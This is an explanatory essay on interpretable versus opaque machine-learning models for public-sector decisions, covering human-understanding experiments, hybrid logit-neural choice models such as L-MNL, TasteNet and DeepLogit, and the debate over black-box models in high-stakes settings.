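Analysts already know what every term means, so they are poor judges of what others will find clear. MIT's *Making machine learning more useful to high-stakes decision makers* describes a project with people in Colorado who screen calls about child welfare. Even a simple model confused them if its inputs lacked plain descriptions. They wanted to know how each factor affected a prediction and why the prediction differed from their intuition, but cared little about how the model did its calculations.

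### Four tests of understanding

Researchers usually test understanding with one of four tasks.

| Task | Example | What success leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the model's output | Will the model expect this traveller to take the bus? | Whether the reader would notice a wrong prediction |
| Name the most important input | Does the fare or the journey time matter more to the model? | Whether changing that input would change behaviour |
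| Spot a mistake | Is anything wrong with this forecast? | Whether the reader would find a less obvious mistake |
| Make a better decision | Should the city cut the fare on this route? | Why the decision improved |

*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) describes two versions of the task of predicting a model's output. In forward simulation, people see an input and an explanation and predict the output. In counterfactual simulation, they also see the original output, and then predict the output for a changed input. A council asking about a new fare needs the counterfactual kind of understanding.

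*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) treats forward simulation, in which people predict the model's output, as a minimum test of an explanation. If an explanation doesn't help people predict the output in a simple, controlled setting, it is unlikely to improve their decisions in practice. But people who can predict the output may still not make better decisions.

Asking people whether they want an explanation is a poor substitute for these tests. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, participants acted as loan officers and used an AI's predictions of default. They undervalued explanations even when the explanations improved their accuracy. When their bonuses depended on repayment and an explanation might reveal that the AI penalised women or non-White borrowers, they asked for the prediction but avoided the explanation.

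### Pupils at risk and house values

*It's Just Not That Simple* (Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues, 2022) tested how well people understood interpretable and opaque models in two public-policy tasks. One was to predict which Portuguese pupils would fail their final year of high school, so that a school could offer tutoring to up to a quarter of them. The other was to predict which houses in King County, Washington, would sell for at least $645,000, so that tax assessors could decide which quarter to inspect.

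The researchers surveyed 168 American school staff about the pupils and 168 people who worked in real estate about the houses. Each person used one interpretable system and one opaque system, in random order. The interpretable system was either a decision tree, shown as a diagram, or a linear regression, shown as a formula. The opaque system was a random forest, with or without a SHAP chart for the individual case. Every system came with an overview that ranked the inputs by importance to the model.

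For each system, people predicted how the model would classify one pupil or house. They then saw another case with the model's output and named the input that most influenced the model overall. Finally, they answered eight questions about how well they understood the system and how confusing they found it.

| Measure | School staff | Real-estate staff |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the output | No significant difference (p = 0.30) | No significant difference (p = 0.30) |
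| Naming the most important input | No significant difference (p = 0.09) | No significant difference (p = 0.11) |
| Feeling of understanding | No significant difference (p = 0.09) | Lower with interpretable models (p = 0.01) |
| Confusion | Higher with interpretable models (p = 0.004) | Higher with interpretable models (p < 0.001) |

Bell and colleagues conclude that people's understanding of the two kinds of model did not differ significantly. That is true of both tasks, but the ratings favoured the opaque models. Among school staff, 41 of the 77 people who saw the linear formula found the system confusing, compared with 14 of the 69 who saw the random forest without SHAP.

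The researchers suggest that extra information overloaded people. This fits the school staff, who were best at predicting the random forest without SHAP. It fits the real-estate staff less well, because those who saw the random forest with SHAP were best at predicting their model's output, and those who saw it without SHAP were significantly worse than those who saw the decision tree.

People had the most trouble naming the most important input when they saw the decision tree. Many chose the input at the top of the diagram or one at the end of a branch, although the overview had ranked the inputs. Of the 76 real-estate staff who saw the tree, 30 chose one input, 24 another and 20 a third, so at most 30 can have been right. Of the 84 who saw the linear formula, 71 chose the same input.

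An input's importance in a decision tree usually depends on all the splits that use it. People can easily mistake the input at the top split for the most important one, because every case passes through that split. Suppose the top split, on living area, removes 20 errors, and two lower splits on building quality remove 15 each. Building quality is the more important input because it removes 30 errors in total.

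### What the survey can show about policymakers

People may have understood one kind of model better than the other, even though the surveys found no significant difference. Each person answered one question of each type per system. With about 160 pairs of answers in each survey, the tests could easily have missed a real gap of five percentage points. The question about the most important input also partly measured whether people used the ranking in front of them. Bell and colleagues acknowledge that the question confused some people, because it showed one pupil or house but asked about the model as a whole.

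The participants worked in relevant fields, which makes them better subjects than a random sample of the public. But they spent only nine or ten minutes on the survey, and no real pupil or house depended on their answers. They did not have to find a fault, make a decision or predict what would happen if a policy changed. The survey is therefore reasonable evidence about front-line staff meeting a new tool for the first time, but weak evidence about an official who works with a model for months or a council that wants to know the effect of a fare.

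Bell and colleagues also suggest that an opaque model can be both the most accurate and the best understood, but no participant saw their most accurate model for the housing data. That model was XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees. It was right on about 85% of the quarter it ranked highest, compared with about 78% for the best interpretable model, which was the study's largest accuracy gap between the two kinds of model. The random forest in the survey scored 78%, the same as the decision tree.

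### Clear models and missed mistakes

Someone who can predict what a model will do may still fail to notice when it is wrong. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) showed this in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, through four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear regression. Some saw its coefficients and others saw only its predictions, and the model used either two inputs or eight. The predictions were almost always the same across versions, so differences in behaviour came from the presentation.

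People who saw the two-input model with its coefficients best predicted its output. But for ordinary apartments, they followed their model no more closely than people who saw the eight-input model without coefficients followed theirs. On average, both groups would have done better by accepting the model's price than by adjusting it.

The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, however many bedrooms the apartment had. The researchers used this to invent an apartment, with one bedroom and three bathrooms, that the model priced far too high. People who could see the coefficients corrected this price less than people who could not. The researchers found the same result with 750 new participants after scaling the prices down to typical American levels.

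In the third experiment, people estimated all the prices before they heard about the model, and revised their estimates afterwards. The researchers measured how far each person moved towards the model:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

Someone who first estimates $800,000, sees a prediction of $1.2 million and settles on $1 million has moved halfway to the prediction, which is a weight of advice of 0.5. The average weight was about the same for the clear two-input model and the opaque eight-input one. This time, people who saw the coefficients were no worse at correcting the model's mistakes.

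The researchers suspected that the coefficients had distracted people from the odd layout, and that making their own estimate first had drawn their attention back to it. In the last experiment, some participants saw a message pointing out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The message helped people correct the price and essentially eliminated the disadvantage of the clear model.

The participants were members of the public looking at a single kind of model, so the size of the effect may be different for officials. An agency could still cheaply copy both remedies by asking staff for their own estimate before they see the model's and by flagging unusual cases automatically. The flags would help only with the kinds of oddity the software can detect.

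### Do explanations improve decisions?

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments. It measured differences with Hedges' g, roughly the gap between two average scores divided by the standard deviation. People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23).

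People and the AI together did well when people alone were better than the AI. In one experiment, the AI identified 73% of birds in photographs correctly, people identified 81%, and people with the AI identified 90%. For detecting fake hotel reviews, the AI again scored 73%, but people alone scored 55% and people with the AI only 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to overrule the AI.

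Explanations made no significant difference on average. The analysis did not compare interpretable models with opaque ones, so it can't show that the choice of model is unimportant. But it is a reason not to assume that adding an explanation makes an opaque model safe to use.

*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the same studies and found a possible reason. Only 10 of the 74 papers included experiments in which participants were told the right answer after each case. People who received both explanations and this feedback tended to do better than the best of human or AI alone (g = 0.30), while those who received explanations without feedback did worse (g = −0.31).

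The favourable figure is uncertain. It comes from 24 results, its plausible range is −0.18 to 0.48, and none of the studies assigned feedback at random. Still, it makes sense that people need to see a model fail before they learn when to doubt it. A caseworker may get such feedback within months, but a council that changes fares every few years gets almost none.

Two experiments from 2026 show why an agency should not assume that people who follow a model's advice understand the model. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people followed an AI's prediction more often when it came with a neutral explanation than when it came alone. That is an improvement only if the AI is right in the extra cases. The overall rate of agreement with the model cannot reveal over-reliance, which means following wrong advice.

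*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports results separately for correct and wrong advice. Explanations raised the share of people who followed correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%, with no measurable drop in how often people overruled wrong advice. This result is more encouraging, but the paper warns against reading it as evidence that explanations help people tell good advice from bad.

### Trials with officials

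Much of this research relies on online workers and simplified tasks, and Amarasinghe and colleagues criticise it for missing the complications of real public decisions. The best evidence from officials at work is a randomised trial reported in *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025). About 170 child-protection workers in a Colorado county met in teams to decide which reported families to investigate. For a random selection of the 4,681 children in the trial, the team could see a score from 1 to 20 for the child's risk of entering foster care within two years.

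The workers knew what the score predicted and which inputs it used, but received no explanation of why a particular child's score was high or low. Hospital admissions for injury were 21% lower among children whose teams could see the score. A broader index of harm fell by 0.05 standard deviations, which was barely statistically significant (p = 0.046). The overall rate of investigation did not change.

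The teams did not simply investigate the cases with the highest scores. The model summarised a family's history but had no information about the new allegation. Notes from the meetings suggest that the score let workers concentrate more on what had changed in the family. Grimon and Mills estimate that workers who had the score did better than the score alone would have.

No group in the trial received explanations, which might have helped further. But the trial shows that officials can benefit from a score even when they cannot tell what produced it, at least when they know what it leaves out and have other information to weigh against it. Before the trial, the workers had practised on examples in which following the score would have been wrong.

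Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen found in *Just Like I Thought* that front-line officials trusted an AI's recommendations when these confirmed their own judgement. Such officials would be least likely to accept the model's advice when it could correct them. *Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?* (2022) describes a field experiment in which explanations that listed the important inputs let decision-makers' existing beliefs influence their decisions. People tend to read such a list as an account of causes, and may fill the gaps with what they already think.

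### Why the type of model is not enough

Researchers often call a model interpretable because of its type. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), a comparison of many models, counts a decision tree as one a person can work through if it has few enough levels. This rule is practical for a study without human subjects, but an agency can't rely on it.

Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *Rules or Weights?*, tested how well people could predict a neural network's output from a simplified explanation of it. They trained networks to classify wines and mushrooms, and gave 340 participants an explanation in the form of a small decision tree, a set of linear weights, or a mixture of the two. When the explanation was on screen, people correctly predicted the mushroom network's output 78.7% of the time with the tree and 65.6% with the weights, compared with 50% for guessing.

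On the wine data, people who had learned from weights predicted 72.3% of outputs correctly once the explanation was off the screen, compared with 63.9% for people who had learned from a tree. The complexity of the explanation made no significant difference. The better format depended on the data, because the mushroom network's output was less linear than the wine network's.

Participants also had to change one input to change the network's answer, which is close to asking what a policy change would do. For wine, they succeeded 43.6% of the time with the weights and 26.8% with the tree. Even these figures overstate how well people can use the explanations, because the researchers had already excluded 300 other people who failed a simple comprehension check.

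The Colorado score came from a logistic regression, which most researchers would class as interpretable. But the regression drew on several hundred candidate inputs, and the workers saw only a number, so the model was opaque to them. An agency can therefore call a model interpretable only for particular readers who have shown that they can do a particular task with it.

### Analysts, auditors and opponents

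Supporters of interpretable models can reply that these experiments tested the wrong readers. A caseworker with ten minutes may not need the coefficients, but an analyst checking the model before release does, as does an auditor or a bus company opposing the new fare. These readers have more time and training, and they are looking for faults in the model as a whole.

The apartment experiments support this reply. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues could design an apartment for which the model would make a bad prediction because they had read its coefficient for bathrooms. They note that this would have been harder with an opaque model. But seeing the coefficients made participants less likely to notice the resulting error.

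None of these experiments measured how well auditors find faults, so this advantage rests on good reasoning and a few examples. It also shrinks as a model grows, because nobody can check several hundred coefficients at a glance. But an agency can show its staff the same simple chart with either a logit or a neural network, and it can give the auditor a full, readable equation only if it uses the logit. So confusion among front-line staff is a good reason to change what they see, but a much weaker reason to abandon the logit.

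### A test to run before adopting a model

An agency can test both models on its own staff in an afternoon. If the decision is about a bus fare, the test needs the officers who will advise the council, the charts and text they would receive, and some past fare changes with known results.

1. Ask each officer to forecast what happened to ridership after several of the past changes.
2. Assign officers at random to the logit or the network. Work through two practice cases with them and reveal the outcomes.
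3. Ask how many riders the model expects the city to lose at a new fare, and which travellers they would be.
4. Include one forecast with a deliberate fault, such as ridership that rises with the fare in one district, and record who notices it.
5. Let officers revise their original forecasts with the model's help. Compare both sets with the actual results, and with what the model would have forecast alone.

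The agency should decide beforehand what result would be good enough. It should also count separately how often officers followed the model when it was right and when it was wrong. Using a language model in place of the officers would save time, but *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* warns that language models can predict the output without using the explanation.

A test this small can reveal only large differences. Suppose 40 officers take part, 20 with each model, and 15 notice the fault in the logit's forecast but only 8 notice it in the network's. That gap of 35 percentage points is more than twice its standard error of about 15 points, so it is probably real. A gap of 10 points could easily be due to chance.

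Auditors need a different test. The agency could plant an error in the data, such as a batch of fares recorded in cents instead of dollars, and fit both models to that data. It could then give two outside analysts one model each and a day to find the error. A single analyst who found the error in one model would know where to look in the other.

If officers do badly with both models, the agency should first change the presentation, for instance by renaming the inputs in plain language or flagging unusual cases. It should then repeat the test with officers who have not seen the planted fault.

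## Building models that combine the two

An agency that wants interpretable coefficients for fares and travel times can still use a neural network by building a combined model. The analyst specifies the part of the utility that contains the policy variables, and the network learns the rest. Published designs differ mainly in how much of the utility the network learns.

### Adding a learned term to the logit

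Sifringer, Lurkin and Alahi (2020), in *Enhancing Discrete Choice Models with Representation Learning*, proposed the Learning Multinomial Logit, or L-MNL. It splits each option's utility into two parts:

V = f(levers) + r(other variables)

Here f is a weighted sum, such as −0.03 × minutes − 0.15 × dollars, and r is the output of a neural network. The software estimates f and r together, and the usual exponential formula turns the utilities into probabilities.

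If the network adds 0.4 to the utility of the bus for travellers of a certain age and income, their probability of taking the bus in the car-and-bus example rises from 50% to about 60%. A $1 fare rise still lowers the bus's utility by 0.15, and the value of travel time is still $12 an hour, because the network's output, r, does not depend on time or fare. Sifringer and colleagues formally require that r stay the same when a lever changes.

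They tested the design on simulated choices whose true utility included the product of two variables. Each of the 100 runs had 1,000 training choices. The table shows the average error in two of the readable coefficients and in their ratio.

| Model | First coefficient | Second coefficient | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit with the correct equation | 6% | 14% | 11% |
| Logit without the product | 27% | 27% | 16% |
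| L-MNL | 7% | 15% | 11% |
| Combined model with every variable in both parts | 60% | 74% | 460% |

The L-MNL did almost as well as the correct logit, but the test favored it because the researchers gave the network exactly the two variables whose product mattered. The logit without the product had a much smaller error in the ratio of coefficients than in the first coefficient. A value of time is such a ratio, so an agency that needs only that may gain little from the network.

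The L-MNL is limited for studying fares because its network can adjust a traveller's overall preference for the bus but not their sensitivity to cost. In the earlier example, travellers on low incomes were five times as sensitive to cost as everyone else. An L-MNL with income in its network would still have a single cost coefficient, so it would predict that equal numbers from both groups would leave the bus.

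### Letting a network set each person's coefficients

Han, Zegras and colleagues (2020), in *A Neural-embedded Choice Model*, designed TasteNet to remove this limitation. Its network sets the coefficients instead of adding a term to the utility:

1. The network takes in a traveller's characteristics, such as age, income and trip purpose, and produces a number u for each coefficient.
2. An output function gives the coefficient the expected sign. For time, it can be −exp(−u), which is negative whatever the value of u. If u is 3.5, the time coefficient is −0.03.
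3. The coefficients go into an ordinary utility equation with the times and costs of the trip.

An analyst can read any traveller's value of time and plot it against income, but cannot easily see why the network chose it.

In a simulation with 10,000 training choices, people's true value of time depended on combinations of income, full-time work and flexible hours. Estimates from a logit that left out these combinations were off by $1.70 an hour on average, compared with about $0.06 for TasteNet.

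Han and colleagues then used the Swiss survey about train, car and Swissmetro to compare TasteNet with three logits. The simplest logit had a log loss of 0.755 on the test data. A second, which let sensitivity to time vary with age, income and trip purpose, scored 0.720. The richest let every coefficient except cost vary with every characteristic and scored 0.698, while TasteNet scored 0.645. The richest logit therefore achieved about half of TasteNet's improvement over the simplest one without using a neural network.

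Part of the other half may come from leakage. Each respondent answered nine questions, and both Han and colleagues and Sifringer and colleagues, who used the same survey, divided the answers at random without keeping each person's together. (Neither training sample is a multiple of nine.)

### Penalising responses in the wrong direction

A third design leaves the whole utility to the network but trains it to respond to price and time in the expected direction. Haj-Yahia, Mansour and Toledo (2025), in *Incorporating domain knowledge in deep neural networks for discrete choice models*, add a penalty to the quantity that training minimises:

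total loss = prediction loss + λ × sum of wrong-way responses

To find the wrong-way responses, the software raises an option's cost or time slightly and checks whether the probability of choosing that option rises. If it does, the software adds the size of the rise to the penalty, which is weighted by λ. The check doesn't use travellers' actual choices, so the software can run it on invented travellers as well as real ones, including at fares that nobody has yet paid.

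On the Swiss survey, the researchers varied each cost from half to one and a half times its actual level:

| Model | Share correct | Log loss | Wrong-way responses to car cost | Negative values of time for car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network without the penalty | 70.0% | 0.679 | 22.5% | 23.9% |
| Network with the penalty | 71.4% | 0.688 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Logit | 66.8% | 0.762 | 0% | 0% |

The penalty removed nearly all the implausible responses with almost no loss of accuracy. The comparison with the logit model is less informative because that model included no interactions between variables.

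Penalising responses in the wrong direction does not ensure that they are the right size. The penalty falls to zero once a response is flat, so a network can satisfy it even if cost has almost no effect on its predictions for some travellers. Value of time is the effect of time divided by the effect of cost, so a tiny cost effect makes it very large. In a version with a separate network for each mode, the median value of time on the Swissmetro data was 42 Swiss francs an hour, but the mean was 251.

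The analyst also has to choose the weight λ. In simulated data, a weight of about 100 removed nearly all negative values of time without harming the fit, and much larger weights made the predictions worse. On the Swiss survey, Haj-Yahia and colleagues found that consistency kept improving up to a weight of about 10,000 in one of their networks, so a weight that works for one data set may not suit another.

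### Building theory into the network

Hsieh, Ke and colleagues (2025), in *Logit neural-network utility*, keep the exponential formula but restrict the first layer of the network to units that have a meaning. They study choices between lotteries. One kind of unit calculates an expected utility. Another is active only when a prize is nearly certain:

certainty unit = max(probability of the prize − threshold, 0)

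A third kind measures outcomes against a reference point, so that the network can treat losses differently from gains.

The researchers trained their models on 169 choice problems and tested them on 45. Expected utility with a simple curve and prospect theory both had a squared error of 1.98 (multiplied by 100). A version of expected utility that could give every prize its own value overfitted, and its error was 19.47. A network containing only expected-utility units had an error of 1.97, so the extra layers alone barely reduced the error. The best network also had the certainty and reference units, and it beat expected utility mainly on lotteries that mixed gains and losses. A transport analyst could similarly add a unit that activates when a trip needs more than one transfer.

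All these designs keep the logit's assumption about the random part of utility. *RUM-NN* (Bagheri, Ghasri and Barlow, 2025) instead uses simulation, drawing the random parts many times from a distribution that the analyst chooses and recording which option has the highest utility each time. With a linear utility and independent Gumbel draws, it reproduces the multinomial logit. The analyst can also let options share random influences, which helps when they are close substitutes, such as two bus services.

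The model by Yun and colleagues learns a graph from the data, with arrows linking travellers' characteristics, and uses it to adjust car ownership when income changes. The graph and a small neural network also adjust the coefficients of a logit model.

The graph leaves out fares and travel times, so it doesn't help forecast the effect of a bus fare change, which alters no traveller's characteristics. It could help with a policy that changes incomes or car ownership, if its arrows run from cause to effect. But different graphs can fit the same data equally well, and the researchers can rule out only obvious impossibilities, such as an arrow leading to gender. Their London graph has an arrow from holding a driving licence to holding an age-based fare concession. They caution that this is not a causal rule, but a planner who used the graph to simulate more people getting licences would also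 find fewer of them entitled to the concession.

### Freezing the coefficients: DeepLogit

*DeepLogit*, by researchers in Singapore, found that approaches like L-MNL and TasteNet struggled to give stable, interpretable coefficients on its data. It therefore estimates the interpretable coefficients first and keeps them fixed when training the network.

Their data are smart-card records of 4.5 million public transport journeys on one weekday in February 2018. The records show only the route each passenger took, so the researchers had to generate the alternatives. They kept the five fastest routes in each of six categories, such as bus only or bus followed by rail. They then built the model in three steps:

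1. Fit a linear logit with four variables: in-vehicle time, walking time for transfers, number of transfers and fare.
2. Freeze the four coefficients at their logit values.
3. Add a more flexible model that also uses 93 other inputs, which describe the type of fare card and the land use around the stops, and train only the new weights.

They tried two flexible models. One adds squares and products of the inputs. The other is a transformer, the kind of network behind language models, with 3.4 million weights.

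| Model | Four coefficients | Share correct | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | Estimated | 75.1% | 0.781 |
| Squares and products | Free | 78.7% | 0.675 |
| Squares and products | Frozen | 77.8% | 0.707 |
| Transformer | Free | 83.6% | 0.496 |
| Transformer | Frozen | 82.9% | 0.524 |

The researchers define the "cost of parameter interpretability" as the accuracy lost by freezing the coefficients. It is 0.9 points for the model with squares and products and 0.7 for the transformer. They round both to one point. The frozen transformer keeps 7.8 of the 8.5 points that the free one gains over the logit.

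Most of the model is still opaque, and the readable fare coefficient is not an estimate. The researchers set it at −1 so that they could express the other coefficients relative to it. A logit already fixes the size of the random part of utility, so fixing the fare coefficient too means assuming how strongly passengers respond to fares, unless the analyst estimates a separate scale factor. The paper lists only three estimated parameters for its logit, and none is a scale factor. A transport authority should therefore not use this model to forecast the effect of a fare change without first estimating the fare coefficient.

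The accuracy gain may also be smaller on new journeys. The researchers split a single day's journeys at random into training and test sets, so many test journeys probably started and ended at the same stops as training journeys. A network this large could have used the land-use figures to recognise those stops.

### When a lever enters the model twice

The frozen version with squares and products shows how a readable coefficient can mislead. For walks of under 15 minutes, the model predicts that a longer walk makes a route more attractive, even though its walking-time coefficient of −2.89 suggests that passengers avoid routes with more walking.

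Freezing and separating the four levers removed 372 weights, exactly the number of products between the 4 levers and the 93 other inputs, so the levers' own squares and products must still be in the model. Walking time therefore affects the utility through those terms as well as through the frozen coefficient, which probably explains the fault. The frozen transformer, in which the levers bypass the network entirely, did not have this fault.

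A coefficient does not show a variable's full effect if the same variable also enters the network. Suppose the true effect of the bus fare on utility is −0.15 per dollar. A combined model could represent this with a readable coefficient of −0.25 and a network that adds 0.10 per dollar, or with a coefficient of −0.05 and a network that subtracts 0.10. Both versions make identical predictions, so data cannot distinguish between them. If the time coefficient is −0.03 per minute, the correct value of time is $12 an hour, but the readable coefficients imply $7.20 in the first version and $36 in the second.

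Variables that decision-makers can't change can safely appear in both the readable part and the network. In one model, Sifringer and colleagues divide cost by income in the readable part and also give income to the network. The cost coefficient keeps its meaning because the network never receives the cost. If a variable that decision-makers can change must enter the network, the analyst should ignore its coefficient and simulate the change through the whole model.

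### Three faults to check for

Keeping the fare out of the network may not be enough if the network receives a close substitute for it. Where fares depend on distance, a network given a trip's start and end points could reconstruct much of the fare and absorb its effect. Sifringer and colleagues varied the correlation between a readable variable and a variable in the network. Up to a correlation of about 0.4, the L-MNL's estimates were nearly as good as those of the correct logit. Above 0.8, they could be worse than those of a logit with the wrong equation.

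An analyst can check for this by trying to predict the fare from the network's inputs. If the prediction is very accurate, the analyst should remove some of those inputs. A stronger test is to simulate choices for the city's real trips using known coefficients, fit the combined model to those choices, and see whether it recovers the coefficients.

The results can also change with the size of the network and with how many of the variables it handles. In the L-MNL simulation, the coefficients were stable with 10 to 100 units in the network, but drifted as it grew much larger and began to overfit. On the Swiss survey, they were stable up to about 200 units. On another survey, with only 1,089 training choices, an L-MNL predicted well when experts had written a detailed readable part, but overfitted and predicted badly when the researchers moved most of those variables into the network.

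The choice of design can matter even more than the size of the network. These are the values of time that three research teams obtained from the Swiss survey, in francs an hour:

| Model | Train | Swissmetro | Car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sifringer and colleagues: logit | 116 | 116 | 116 |
| Sifringer and colleagues: L-MNL | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| Han and colleagues: simplest logit | 80 | 84 | 61 |
| Han and colleagues: TasteNet (average) | 140 | 106 | 101 |
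| Haj-Yahia and colleagues: logit | 118 | 85 | 116 |
| Haj-Yahia and colleagues: network with penalty (median) | 27 | 40 | 92 |

Sifringer and colleagues report that the L-MNL raised the value of time from 0.52 to 0.94, but they divided the cost coefficient by the time coefficient. The table uses the correct ratio, time over cost, which shows that the L-MNL nearly halved the value of time. TasteNet's values of time were 26% to 74% higher than those from the simplest logit it was compared with.

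The teams cleaned the survey data differently, and Han and colleagues fixed the cost coefficient at −1, as in the Singapore study, so the figures are not strictly comparable. Still, the teams present all three designs as improvements on the logit, yet their estimates of the value of an hour on a train differ by a factor of five. An analyst should fit a combined model with several network sizes and random starts, preferably with more than one design, and give decision-makers the range of results. The question remains open if values within that range would lead to different decisions.

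Freezing a coefficient prevents it from drifting but also preserves any error in the original logit. Suppose buses with higher fares run more often, and a logit that leaves out frequency estimates a fare coefficient of −0.05 instead of −0.15. Adding a network that takes frequency as an input will improve the predictions, but the frozen coefficient stays at −0.05. In the car-and-bus example, the model would predict that a $1 fare rise loses about 12 passengers per 1,000 travellers, although the true loss is 37.

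The Singapore logit may have a similar fault, because it has no term for rail. The researchers suspect that passengers accept longer walks in order to travel by rail. If so, the frozen walking coefficient partly reflects their preference for rail and understates how much they dislike walking.

To check for this, the analyst can add the network, still keeping the levers out of it, then free the coefficients and see how far they move. When the Singapore researchers freed the coefficients in a model with squares and products, the one for in-vehicle time went from −2.45 to −0.71. They took this as a reason to freeze the coefficient, but the change could also mean that the logit's value was wrong or that the squared terms had taken over part of the effect. If a coefficient moves a lot, the analyst should look for the missing variable. If the fare is the lever, the best check is the measured effect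 of a past fare change.

### When a better logit would do

Yun and colleagues provide the most useful comparison because they gave their logit the same variables and interactions as their combined model. They also split their data by respondent in Seoul and by household in London. The combined model predicted 58.4% of choices correctly in Seoul, compared with 58.3% for the logit, and 74.2% in London, compared with 74.0%. An ordinary neural network reached only 59.3% and 74.6%, so a combined model had little room to improve on the logit.

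Before building a combined model, an analyst can test whether one is needed by adding plausible terms to the logit and then comparing it with an ordinary neural network on people whose data was not used to fit either model. If the two perform similarly, the better-specified logit will do as well as a combined model and will be much easier to check.

Combining the two is more likely to be worth the extra work if a clear gap in accuracy remains, the agency has many thousands of observations, and the gap seems to come from complicated differences between people or places. An L-MNL suits cases where those differences affect how much people like each option. TasteNet is better if they affect sensitivity to time or cost. If the response to price itself may have an unexpected shape, a network that is penalized for responses in the wrong direction is more flexible and so more likely to find it.

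An agency can also learn from a combined model without adopting it. If TasteNet shows that sensitivity to cost falls sharply above a certain income, the analyst can give the logit a separate cost coefficient for people above that income and test whether it then predicts as accurately as TasteNet.

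## Making the choice, and when the opaque model should win

An agency may improve its logit, try a combined model, and still find that an ordinary neural network predicts best. Researchers disagree about what the agency should do then. Much of the argument concerns medicine and criminal justice, where someone can lose their life or liberty because of a wrong prediction.

### The case for interpretable models

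In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that people making high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models instead of trying to explain opaque ones. She thinks they would usually lose little or no accuracy by doing so. When the data are a table with meaningful columns, she often finds no significant difference between neural networks and much simpler models.

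Rudin draws partly on her work predicting failures in New York City's electricity grid, using records that went back to the 1890s. On a fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. By reading the models, the team found errors in the data and false assumptions about how the data arose, and fixing these improved the predictions significantly. The most accurate models the team found were small and readable.

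Her best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. On data from Broward County, Florida, three rules about age, sex and earlier offences did about as well. COMPAS needs more than 130 inputs. If staff enter 1% of inputs wrongly, about 73% of COMPAS forms (1 − 0.99^130) will contain at least one mistake, compared with about 3% of forms with three inputs.

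The COMPAS comparison is weaker evidence against neural networks than it looks. Experts designed COMPAS by hand, and Rudin notes that it would count as interpretable if its owner published it. The example shows that a simple public model can match a secret one, which is mainly an argument for transparency.

Rudin also objects to post-hoc explanations. If an explanation matched the opaque model in every case, the agency could discard the model and use the explanation. Any explanation simpler than the model must therefore be wrong in some cases, and the user can't tell which. An explanation can also give the right predictions for the wrong reasons. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin thinks COMPAS may not depend on race, except through race's correlation with age and criminal history.

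She concedes that interpretable models can take much more expertise and computing to build, and that some high-stakes task might need an opaque model, although she had not yet found such a task. Her definition of "interpretable" is also broad enough to include models that are only lightly constrained, for instance to respond to an input in the expected direction. Some of the combined models in the previous section might qualify, even though nobody can understand most of their weights.

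### The case for proven accuracy

Defenders of opaque models in medicine reply that doctors have always used treatments whose workings they did not understand. Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they still don't know exactly how lithium steadies mood. They had good reason to use both drugs because patients got better.

Treatments based on plausible theories have harmed patients. Surgeons long treated breast cancer by removing as much tissue as possible, on the theory that this would stop the cancer returning, until trials showed that less drastic operations worked as well. In one trial, researchers gave beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer, expecting the supplements to protect them. Those who took the supplements had more lung cancer and more deaths than those who didn't.

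On this view, a readable model can mislead people in the same way a plausible theory can. Its coefficients describe associations, but a doctor may mistake them for causes. Choosing a less accurate model also harms people, such as patients whose disease it misses. And the alternative to a neural network is often a doctor's judgement, which nobody can read either. These defenders would still limit each network to tasks on which it has proved accurate, compare it with current practice in trials, and keep auditing it afterwards.

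### How each side can answer the other

Supporters of interpretable models can answer that a drug has to pass randomised trials, which measure its effect on patients, while many prediction models are tested only on held-out records. A model can pass that test by repeating patterns in the records, including misleading ones. Rudin cites a network for reading X-rays that had learned to recognise the word "portable" on the image, which described the machine and not the patient's lungs. The comparison with aspirin also supports using an opaque model only if no readable model is as good.

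Defenders of the neural network can answer that the accuracy gap, though usually small, may be large in a particular case. If fair testing finds a real gap, an agency that rejects the network accepts errors it could have avoided. The experiments with apartment prices also showed that people can miss a model's faults even when they can read its coefficients.

Neither side has a reason to prefer the network when a readable model is just as accurate. This should happen fairly often, because many different models tend to fit the same table of data about equally well. The two sides still disagree about whether testing alone can show that an opaque model is safe to use, and experience in medicine suggests a different answer from experience in weather forecasting.

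### The pneumonia model that nobody used

In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), Caruana, Lou and colleagues describe a large American project of the mid-1990s that predicted which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Its researchers measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor. Guessing scores 0.5. On one data set a neural network scored 0.86 and a logistic regression 0.77, and on another the network was ahead by about 0.02. The researchers still chose logistic regression for use with patients.

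The reason was the misleading pattern described earlier, in which intensive care made asthma look protective. A less accurate model with readable rules had learned that asthma lowers the risk of death, and the researchers were sure that the network had learned it too. They knew several ways to correct the network for asthma, but they couldn't tell what else needed correcting. If pregnant women also received extra care, for example, the network might have learned to recommend sending them home.

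Their caution seems to have been justified. Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted a generalised additive model to 14,199 patients from the project, 10.9% of whom had died. People can view the effect of each input as a curve, and the effects of ten pairs of inputs as heat maps. In this model, asthma lowered the predicted risk of death, as did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. The original project had not noticed the last two, and the researchers suspect that these patients also received earlier or more aggressive care.

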